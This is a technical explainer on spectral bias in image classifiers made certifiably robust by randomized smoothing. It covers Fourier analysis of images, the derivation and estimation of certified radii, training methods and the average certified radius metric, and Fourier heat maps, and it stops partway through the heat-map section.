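# Spectral bias in certifiably robust image classifiers and their robustness to frequency-specific perturbations

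## Image frequencies and the two meanings of spectral bias

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "dog" or "lorry". A certifiably robust classifier also supplies a proof that no change to the picture smaller than a stated size can alter the label. Randomized smoothing works better on large networks than the other known ways to obtain such proofs. It runs an ordinary network on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

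Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested certifiably robust classifiers on corrupted images in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2022). The classifiers' guarantees weakened relatively little under pixel noise and compression, which disturb fine detail, but much more under fog, frost and faded contrast, which disturb the broad pattern of light and dark.

Sun and colleagues call this unevenness spectral bias. The term has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, where it describes how a network learns smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. The two meanings depend on different notions of frequency, and work on robust classifiers draws on both meanings.

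### An image as a sum of waves

Take a greyscale picture N pixels wide and N high, and write x(m, n) for the brightness at row m and column n. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the picture as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes that crosses the whole frame. Two whole numbers, u and v, identify a wave: they count the cycles it completes from top to bottom and from left to right. With the scaling that *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) uses, the coefficient of wave (u, v) is

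X(u, v) = (1/N) Σ x(m, n) exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The same formula with a plus sign in the exponent, applied to the coefficients, gives back the picture exactly. Other texts, such as *NFIG* (2025), put the whole scaling factor in the inverse formula, which changes the units and nothing else.

Each coefficient is a complex number with a length and an angle. The length is the amplitude, or the strength of the stripes, and its square is the power. The angle is the phase, which determines where the stripes sit in the frame. Phase is important to how we see an image because edges appear where many waves line up. Sun and colleagues treat phase as carrying most of an image's meaning.

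The spatial frequency of a wave is f = √(u² + v²), with u and v counted from zero in either direction. At f = 0 the wave is constant, and its coefficient is N times the picture's mean brightness. The highest-frequency wave, with N/2 cycles in both directions, switches between light and dark at every pixel, like a checkerboard. Colour pictures have three channels, and the transform applies to each separately. Much of the research in this area uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels square, so it consists of 3,072 numbers across the three channels. ImageNet, the usual larger test, has 1,000 classes, and networks generally take its pictures at 224 pixels square.

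Researchers on certified robustness mostly measure the size of a change to a picture by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Suppose that values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 is a perturbation of norm 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.01, in a checkerboard, gives the same norm. Turning one black pixel white changes only about a thousandth of the picture but has norm √3, or about 1.73, which is about three times as large.

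With the scaling above, the squared l2 norm of a perturbation equals the sum of its power over all frequencies (Parseval's identity). We can therefore calculate what share of the squared norm comes from low spatial frequencies and what share from high ones. The norm depends only on the total, so an l2 certificate covers perturbations of every spatial frequency out to the same radius.

### Where natural images hold their energy

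In photographs of ordinary scenes, power falls steeply as spatial frequency f rises. It is usually described as proportional to 1/f^α, with α near 2. Amplitude is the square root of power, so it falls as 1/f^(α/2), or roughly 1/f. Doubling the frequency therefore reduces power to about a quarter and amplitude to about half. Researchers have known about this pattern since 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025).

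Papers often confuse the exponents for amplitude and power. Sun and colleagues write that the amplitude spectrum follows 1/f^α with α near 2, which is the figure for power. *Beyond Compression* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and refers to a "1/f power spectrum", which gives power the exponent for amplitude. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024), a survey of image statistics, puts the exponent for amplitude between 0.8 and 1.5 on average, most often about 1.2, and the exponent for power at twice that. For CIFAR-10, *Flicker-DDPM* (Mao and Li, 2026) fitted a line to the power spectrum of all 50,000 training images and obtained α = 2.70 ± 0.08.

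Between one and sixteen cycles per image, power falls 256-fold if α is 2, about 1,800-fold at Mao and Li's value, and 65,536-fold if 2 is the exponent for amplitude rather than power. Sun and colleagues' argument from the power law depends only on a steep decline, so it still holds after the correction.

It is less obvious why the decline is so regular. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the basic intuition that tree trunks contribute power at low frequencies and leaves at high ones. A standard explanation for the power law, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* credits to work from 1997, treats a scene as a collage of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law, so that no single scale stands out. The law describes large and varied collections of images and may not hold for specialised ones. For example, *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of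 radiological images* describes the amplitude spectra of such images as highly unnatural.

A 32-by-32 grid has 1,023 frequencies besides the constant one, and 48 of them, under 5 per cent, have f of 4 or less. If Mao and Li's fitted law held at every frequency, those 48 would contain nearly four fifths of the energy, not counting the mean brightness.

### Why pixel noise counts as high-frequency and fog as low

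Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel, has an expected power of σ² at every frequency. This is because each Fourier coefficient of the noise is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, and the squared magnitudes of the weights add up to the same total at every frequency. Noise with a flat spectrum like this is called white, and the 48 coarsest waves hold under 5 per cent of its energy.

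Noise with a flat spectrum counts as high-frequency only relative to the image it is added to. The ratio of noise power to image power grows as f^α, so on CIFAR-10 the noise is about 1,800 times stronger, relative to the image, at sixteen cycles than at one. It therefore obscures fine texture but leaves coarse structure almost intact. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) made explicit the convention that "high" and "low" describe a corruption relative to the spectrum of natural images.

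Yin and colleagues needed the convention to sort common corruptions, which are forms of unintended damage to images. The standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, contain corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. CIFAR-10-C has fifteen corruptions of four kinds (noise, blur, weather and digital processing), each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original CIFAR-10 validation image from its corrupted version and averaged the amplitude spectra of the differences.

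Noise had much of its energy at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes had much of theirs at low frequencies. Fog adds a smooth haze, so its energy is mostly at low frequencies. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the image's mean brightness, so the change is a scaled copy of the image with the mean removed. It therefore has energy at the same frequencies as the image itself, which in a photograph are mostly low.

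Sun and colleagues sorted the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C into three groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| High-frequency | Gaussian noise, impulse noise, shot noise, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| Mid-frequency | defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur; elastic distortion |
| Low-frequency | brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast |

The borders between frequency categories depend partly on method. Blur removes fine detail, so the difference between a sharp picture and its blurred copy consists largely of fine detail, and Yin and colleagues therefore treat many blurs as high-frequency. Sun and colleagues grouped corruptions by how similar the spectra of the corrupted pictures looked, which put blur in the middle group. Yin and colleagues also count most of the spectrum as "high", because the filter behind their measure of high-frequency energy discards only waves with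 two cycles or fewer in at least one direction. Results for noise and fog can be compared safely across papers, but comparing results for blur requires checking how each paper defines the categories.

### Adversarial perturbations, adversarial training and certificates

Unlike common corruptions, which do not depend on the classifier, an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image chosen to make a particular classifier go wrong. It is often too faint for a person to notice. Yin and colleagues observed that, for ordinarily trained networks, these perturbations have more of their energy in high frequencies.

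Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each step, an algorithm looks for a perturbation, within a fixed norm limit, that raises the network's error on the current pictures, and the network then trains on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Networks trained this way resist attacks much better, but experimenters have only measured this resistance against the attacks they tried. Sun and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers propose new defences and attacks designed for those defences then break them.

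A certificate is meant to end the cycle. It proves that one classifier's label for one image stays the same under every perturbation with a norm below a certain value, called the certified radius, including perturbations nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing calculates this radius from how consistently the underlying network labels noisy copies of the image, using a formula derived in the next section. A network trained without noise is bad at labeling noisy images consistently, so its designers usually add Gaussian noise to the training images too, which is called Gaussian augmentation.

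Fog typically changes a picture by far more than any certified radius, so the certificate for a clear picture does not extend to its foggy version. However, one can compute a new radius around the foggy picture. Sun and colleagues measured these new radii, so their results describe how strong the guarantee is for a picture that is already damaged.

### Spectral bias as an order of learning

In its older sense, spectral bias concerns the network as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish the frequencies of this function from those of an image. Image frequency is the rate at which brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Response frequency, which can also be called function frequency, is the rate at which the network's output changes as pixel values change. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, each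 image is a function on a two-dimensional grid, while the classifier is a function on a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel, and its frequencies are defined in that space.

The term "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's simplest experiment, the input was a number between 0 and 1 and the target was a sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the interval. A six-layer network trained on 200 evenly spaced points of this curve fitted the slowest wave first and the fastest last. The order stayed the same when the fast waves had up to ten times the amplitude of the slow ones.

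They also randomly perturbed the trained weights, and the high-frequency components of the learned function decayed well before the low-frequency ones. A high-frequency function seems to require many weights to be finely adjusted to one another, and such settings fill only a small part of the space that training explores.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao independently made the same observation in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) and called it the "frequency principle". A Fourier transform over thousands of dimensions cannot be computed, so in the 2019 paper Xu and colleagues used two other methods. They followed the network's output along the single direction in which the dataset's images vary most. They also smoothed the labels over nearby images to split the target into a slowly varying part and a remainder. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with several kinds of network,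 the slowly varying part converged first.

The leading explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, give a compact derivation. Let e be the list of the network's errors on the training examples, output minus target. Under gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, the errors obey

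de/dt = −K e.

K is the kernel, a square matrix with one row and one column per training example. Each entry measures how strongly a weight change that moves the output on one example also moves the output on another. Because K is symmetric, the error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of K, and a part with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). The time needed to reduce that part to a given fraction of its initial size is proportional to 1/λ.

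Spectral bias follows if smooth functions have the large eigenvalues. For shallow, very wide networks, Basri et al. showed in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) that the time to learn a component of frequency k is proportional to k², so a component with ten cycles takes a hundred times as long to learn as one with a single cycle. A numerical check in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) found eigenvalues that fall as k^(−2.01).

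The derivation assumes that K stays constant, which is true only in the limit of infinite width. In real networks, the kernel changes as the network learns features. Jiang and colleagues call convergence when the kernel changes "a largely open question". *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (November 2026) similarly argues that fixed-kernel analyses establish that the bias exists and how severe it is, but say little about how to change a network of finite size to reduce it. The bias also depends on the training algorithm. When Jiang and colleagues replaced plain gradient descent with the Gauss–Newton method, which rescales each step by an estimate of curvature, nearly all parts of the error shrank at the same rate in the fixed-kernel setting.

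*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks favour the principal modes of their dataset, the directions in which the examples vary most, and that the preference for low frequencies is a special case of this bias. This result also comes from a simplified setting, in which networks are very deep and behave almost linearly.

Full-sized image classifiers show spectral bias in the older sense. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) blurred the training labels of CIFAR-10 by an amount that varied as a wave across the space of all images, and tested whether the network learned the wave. The network learned slow waves almost at once but did not learn sufficiently fast ones in 250 passes through the data. After training, the output varied slowly along a straight path between two images of the same class, especially in more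 accurate networks, and faster between images of different classes.

### Spectral bias as uneven reliance on scales of detail

In its second sense, spectral bias refers to spatial frequencies. A classifier has this bias if its predictions depend more on some scales of detail than on others, or if it is more robust to perturbations at some scales than at others.

Images contain usable information at both ends of the frequency spectrum, so the classification task does not force a network to rely on either end. The network's training data and architecture determine which information it comes to depend on. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after removing nearly all the fine detail. Only blobs of colour remained, but accuracy was still above 30 per cent. When they instead removed nearly all the coarse structure, accuracy reached 50 per cent, even though the pictures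 looked blank to a person until the researchers rescaled them.

The frequencies a classifier relies on depend heavily on the data. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from test pictures and measured the loss of accuracy. Networks trained on tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces drew most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. This reliance hurt performance, since deleting those frequencies from both the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent. The same networks lost as much as 70 per cent of their accuracy in mild fog but little under mild blur. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 relied on the spectrum more evenly, though still mostly on its lower part.

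These networks were trained without noise, so classifiers without certification can also rely disproportionately on coarse content. Noise training pushes classifiers in that direction on datasets where ordinary training would leave a more even balance between coarse and fine content. A later section discusses why.

### How the two senses come apart

Two artificial examples show that neither kind of frequency determines the other. Both take greyscale pictures 32 pixels square.

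The first example is a score computed by multiplying the pixel values by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, adding them up and dividing by 32. This score is linear in the image, so it changes at a constant rate in any direction through image space, without oscillating. Its function frequency is therefore as low as that of any non-constant function. Yet the score is exactly the Fourier coefficient of the checkerboard, which is the highest spatial frequency the pixel grid can represent. Brightening every pixel equally leaves the score unchanged because the positive and negative terms cancel. A network with a strong bias towards low function frequencies could easily learn this score, and the resulting classifier would depend entirely on the highest spatial frequency.

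The second example computes sin(200πb), where b is the mean brightness of the picture. This score depends only on spatial frequency zero, so fine texture can't affect it unless the texture changes the mean. But the score oscillates rapidly as a function of b. Raising b by 0.01 takes it through a complete cycle, and raising b by 0.005, a perturbation of norm 0.16, reverses its sign.

Networks trained on real photographs fall between these extremes, and for them the two kinds of frequency are somewhat connected. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues repeated their label experiment with waves that ran along particular directions in the space of images, each itself a Fourier wave. At a fixed function frequency, networks learned the label wave more readily when its direction was a coarse pattern than when it was a fine one. The researchers did not determine why. Photographs vary more along coarse directions,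 which gives the network more to learn from there, but the convolutional architecture could also be responsible.

The account in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* would favour the first explanation. The 1/f² law and the rough interchangeability of positions in a photograph imply that the principal modes of photographs are approximately coarse waves. If networks learn the principal modes of their data first, early learning should therefore rely more on coarse content. This is an inference from a simplified theory, and the paper's worked example uses one-dimensional inputs.

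More direct evidence comes from CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match pictures with text. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) replaced the activation functions in these models with smoother versions, which pushes the network towards simpler functions. They measured how far the output moved when they blended the coarse, middle or fine content of one picture into another. In the smaller of two models, sensitivity to fine content fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while sensitivity to coarse content barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. The larger model showed the same tendency less consistently, as its sensitivity to fine content rose at one intermediate setting before falling. In these networks, smoother functions tend to go with relying relatively more on coarse content, but this is only an observed pattern, so each property still has to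 be measured directly.

### Two descriptions of the same kind of classifier

Even within the second sense, the wording can misleadingly make findings seem contradictory. Yin and colleagues concluded that networks trained with noise are "biased towards low frequency information", while Sun and colleagues concluded that certifiably robust models are "biased towards high-frequency noises". The classifiers that Sun and colleagues certified were also all trained with noise, in the form of Gaussian augmentation.

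Yin and colleagues describe what the classifier uses and Sun and colleagues describe what it withstands, but their findings agree. If a classifier's score depends almost entirely on the coarse, low-frequency part of an image, noise that falls mainly on the fine, high-frequency part hardly changes the score, whereas fog alters the part the score depends on. For such a classifier, relying on low frequencies and tolerating high-frequency noise are the same property.

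Yin and colleagues tested this directly by putting a filter in front of the network that passed only coarse content, forcing the network to rely on low frequencies. The filter produced the same pattern, with better accuracy on noise and blur and worse accuracy on fog and reduced contrast. Adversarially trained networks have no such filter but are also weak on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network scored 85.66 per cent and an adversarially trained one 55.29 per cent.

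A classifier that ignores a frequency band must tolerate any perturbation confined to it, but one that tolerates such perturbations may still use the band if the evidence there is strong enough to outweigh them. Measuring use therefore requires tests that remove content, like those of Şirin and colleagues, because tests that add perturbations measure only tolerance.

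## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

In randomized smoothing, the network that labels the noisy copies is the base classifier, f, and it can have any architecture. Its most common label for an image x is the output of the smoothed classifier, g:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each pixel in each colour channel. The designer chooses σ in advance and normally uses the same σ for every image.

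Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a classifier, using tools from differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that follows from the vote shares alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, still ranks certificates of this type above those based on differential privacy.

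Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation of x with l2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. All the other classes together have probability 1 − pA, so pB cannot exceed that. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives the simpler formula that most papers use:

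R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. This is smaller than the full formula's radius when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. If pB were 0.05, for example, the full formula would give 0.37. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the simpler formula certifies nothing once pA is one half or less, while the full one still can. For example, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.15 give a radius of 0.11 at the same σ.

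The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 32-by-32 colour picture, noise with σ = 0.25 has a norm of about 0.25 × √3072, or 13.9, which is 43 times the radius in the first example. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the small adversarial perturbation.

### Why the bound holds and why it is tight

The proof uses only f's vote shares. Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and fix a perturbation δ. Moving from x to x + δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. How many votes A loses depends on which images f classifies as A. Nobody can map that region for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case.

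At any point x′, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

exp(δ·(x′ − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²),

which grows as x′ moves in the direction of δ. An opponent designing f must give A a share pA of the original cloud but wants A to have as little as possible of the shifted one. The best strategy is to assign A the points where this ratio is lowest, and those are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses.

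With a flat boundary, only position along δ matters. Along that line the original cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. Sliding the curve a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves A with a vote share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower bound on A's share of the votes is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example with σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, a perturbation of norm 0.2 leaves A with at least 68 per cent of the votes, and one of norm 0.32 could reduce its share to half.

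The bound is tight because f could be the flat-boundary classifier. We therefore can't certify a larger radius from pA alone. Real networks have curved boundaries, and their smoothed versions are often robust some way beyond R. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found label-changing perturbations within 1.5R for 17 per cent of the certified images and within 2R for 53 per cent.

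*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that also explains the factor of one half in the full formula. Write p(x) for the vote share of any one class, and call Φ⁻¹(p(x)) that class's score. The paper shows that the score changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when x moves by δ. This makes the score a Lipschitz function, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. The leading class's score can therefore fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ while the runner-up's rises by at most the same amount, so the two scores cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals the original gap between them.

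Smoothing is a convolution with a Gaussian, so it shrinks the high function frequencies in the network's output most. If part of the output oscillates as the image changes, repeating after a distance L in image space, smoothing multiplies its amplitude by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). The score sin(200πb) from the previous section, where b is the mean brightness of a greyscale picture, repeats after a distance of 0.32. With σ = 0.25, smoothing would reduce it to about six millionths of its size.

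The checkerboard score from the same section is linear in the image, so smoothing does not change it. Cohen and colleagues proved that a two-class linear classifier is identical to its smoothed version, and that the formula gives the input's exact distance from the decision boundary. Smoothing therefore suppresses high function frequencies but does not inherently favor any spatial frequencies, so any bias toward coarse or fine content comes from the base classifier.

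### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. With their usual settings, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, by a method that overestimates pA with probability at most α = 0.001.
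4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a class picked for having the most votes in a batch tends to have an inflated count in that batch. The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of pA at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 0.001. Voráček (2024) describes this bound in detail in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

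If the candidate receives 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, slightly below the 0.320 that the exact probability would give. If it receives 90 of 100 votes, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius is only 0.19.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. When all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81, no certified radius can exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. The limit applies even to a network that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

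For this reason, published curves of certified accuracy against radius drop suddenly to zero at their right-hand end. Voráček softens the drop with a randomized version of the confidence bound. To save computation, he also uses confidence sequences, which remain valid after any number of votes. The program can therefore stop as soon as there are enough votes to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius.

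Certification is slow because each image needs many runs of the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Obtaining a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, though the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

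A larger σ increases both the radius for a given vote share and the largest radius that can be certified, but the added noise also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 had an accuracy of 67 per cent and was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49 per cent of images. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44 per cent, but the classifier was correct with a certified radius of at least 3 on 12 per cent of images.

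### Training the base classifier and scoring the result

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f labels noisy copies of an image consistently. Cohen and colleagues therefore followed Lecuyer and colleagues in training f with Gaussian augmentation, using the same σ as in certification. Three later methods build on this approach.

Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv combines Gaussian augmentation with adversarial training. At each step, it searches within a fixed distance of the training image for the point where the smoothed classifier g gives the correct class the lowest probability, then trains the base network f on noisy copies of that point. The search averages the class probabilities over the noise before computing the loss, so it attacks g. Averaging the losses instead gives an attack on f that survives noise, a kind of attack Cohen and colleagues had found ineffective.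 Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of f, which gave noticeably weaker certificates. SmoothAdv training doesn't provide a guarantee by itself, so the trained network must still be certified by sampling.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains the network to enlarge the certified radius directly, without adversarial attacks. Vote counts change in jumps and so provide no gradient to follow. MACER therefore replaces each vote with the network's class probabilities, averages them over 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10, and calculates a radius from those averages. For each correctly classified image, it adds a penalty if the radius falls short of a target. The penalty stops at the target because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 1 and would otherwise make training unstable.

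Consistency regularization is simpler. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) add a loss term that penalises disagreement between the prediction on each noisy copy and the average prediction over the copies. If f gave the same answer on every noisy copy, pA would be 1. The method works well with just two copies per training image.

To compare such methods, Zhai and colleagues reported the average certified radius (ACR) over a test set D of images x with correct labels y:

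ACR = (1/|D|) Σ R(x) · 1[g(x) = y].

The last factor is 1 if the smoothed classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a misclassified image adds nothing, however large its radius. The ACR also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Jeong and Shin's results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 include the following:

| Training method | ACR | Correct at radius 0 | Correct and certified at radius 1 | Training time |
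|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7% | 22.0% | 4.6 hours |
| SmoothAdv, tuned settings | 0.717 | 53.1% | 37.2% | 23.1 hours |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 34.8% | 14.1 hours |
| Gaussian augmentation with consistency regularization | 0.737 | 59.0% | 37.8% | 8.7 hours |

Zhai and colleagues had reported a higher ACR for MACER, 0.726. Jeong and Shin traced the difference to the test images, since they used the full test set and Zhai and colleagues used 500 consecutive images.

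In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using the ACR to evaluate smoothing. (The first author is not the Sun who led the 2022 corruption study.) Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They found that the newer training methods gain ACR on easy images while lowering pA on hard ones. In the table, every method with a higher ACR than Gaussian augmentation has lower accuracy at radius 0, which is consistent with this finding.

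ACR can be misleading. A program that labels every picture "cat" is right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, and with σ = 1 it gets the maximum radius of 3.81 on those pictures. Its ACR is therefore 0.38, compared with 0.542 for the Gaussian-augmentation network that Jeong and Shin tested at the same σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of pA over the test images instead of ACR.

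The ACR alone also cannot show whether a corruption has shrunk the radii or made more labels wrong. If fog halves a classifier's ACR, every radius may have halved, or half the labels may now be wrong while the other radii are unchanged. This matters for work on corruptions, where Sun and colleagues used the ACR as their main measure in 2022.

### Smoothing among certified methods in 2025 and 2026

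Smoothing is no longer the only certified defence that works on full-resolution ImageNet, as it was when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading families of methods for l2 perturbations, smoothing and Lipschitz networks. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change, so a single run gives a certified radius with no sampling and no chance of error. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. A later section discusses how Lipschitz networks behave on corrupted images.

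Smoothing can turn any existing network into a certified one, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) counts smoothing's heavy computation and merely probabilistic guarantee as serious obstacles to practical use. Recent work on smoothing has changed the base classifier and the choice of σ. Many systems now use denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Together, the two networks act as the base classifier f.

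In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use denoisers of this kind and let σ vary from image to image. They proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified region. A second smoothed network sets σ and has its own certified radius, within which σ stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Inference takes about 60 per cent more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was 15 to 20 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapted σ to the image.

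The 2022 comparison of corruptions covered smoothed classifiers trained with Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv or MACER. Its results might not apply to classifiers built on diffusion denoisers.

### Where visible corruptions lie

Adding 0.1 to every value of a 32-by-32 colour picture makes it visibly brighter. The norm of this change is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, nearly six times the largest radius that the usual sampling can certify with σ = 0.25. The largest uniform shift within that radius is 0.95/√3072, or about 0.017 per pixel value, roughly four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For an image with pA = 0.9, the largest certified shift is less than two steps.

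The limit on the norm is the same at every other spatial frequency, because the smoothing noise is equally strong in every direction. (A later section covers smoothing noise that is stronger at some frequencies than at others.)

Visible pixel noise also lies outside the certified region. Noise with standard deviation 0.04 has a norm of about 2.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture, more than twice the maximum radius, so the certificate for the clean picture can't explain why smoothed classifiers cope with it. The smoothing procedure partly explains this, because the noise it adds combines with the noise already in the picture. Averaged over many noisy pictures, the votes match those f would give at a total noise level of √(0.25² + 0.04²), or 0.253, which makes almost no difference to a network trained at 0.25. Fog shifts the picture in a particular direction, so it doesn't combine with the smoothing noise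 in this way.

A foggy picture has its own votes and its own radius, so misclassifying it does not contradict the certificate for the clear picture. If the votes on the foggy picture are divided, its radius is small or the procedure abstains.

Nearly all the votes can also go to the wrong class. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose f correctly labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of a clear picture of a lorry, but labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a foggy picture of it "ship". With σ = 0.25 and exact vote shares, the correct prediction has a radius of 0.32 and the wrong one has a radius of 0.58. On a test set, the ACR counts the foggy picture as zero because the right answer is known. Outside a test set, there is no known label to show that the prediction with the larger radius is wrong.

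## Testing a classifier one frequency at a time

Fog and reduced contrast change many spatial frequencies at once, so a classifier's score on them doesn't show which frequencies it is weak at. Researchers can find these frequencies with a Fourier heat map. They add a wave of a single frequency to each test image, measure the classifier's error rate, and repeat this for every frequency. Yin and colleagues used heat maps in 2019 to compare ordinary networks with networks trained on noisy images. Sun and colleagues adapted the method to certified classifiers in 2022.

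### Building a Fourier heat map

Each cell of the map belongs to one frequency (i, j), where i and j count the cycles a wave completes down and across the frame. Filling in a cell takes four steps:

1. Build the wave U with frequency (i, j) and scale it to an l2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply U by the chosen perturbation norm v and, at random, by +1 or −1. Add the result to a test image, treating each colour channel separately.
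3. Do the same to many other test images and run the classifier on all of them.
4. Record the share of images that the classifier gets wrong.

The perturbed image is x + rvU, where r is the random sign. A negative sign swaps the light and dark stripes. The finished map has the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

A wave with real pixel values has two Fourier coefficients of equal size, at (i, j) and at the mirror-image position across the centre, so every map is symmetrical. A map for 32-by-32 pictures has 1,024 cells. Four of the frequencies are their own mirror images and the other 1,020 form 510 pairs, so there are 514 different waves to test.

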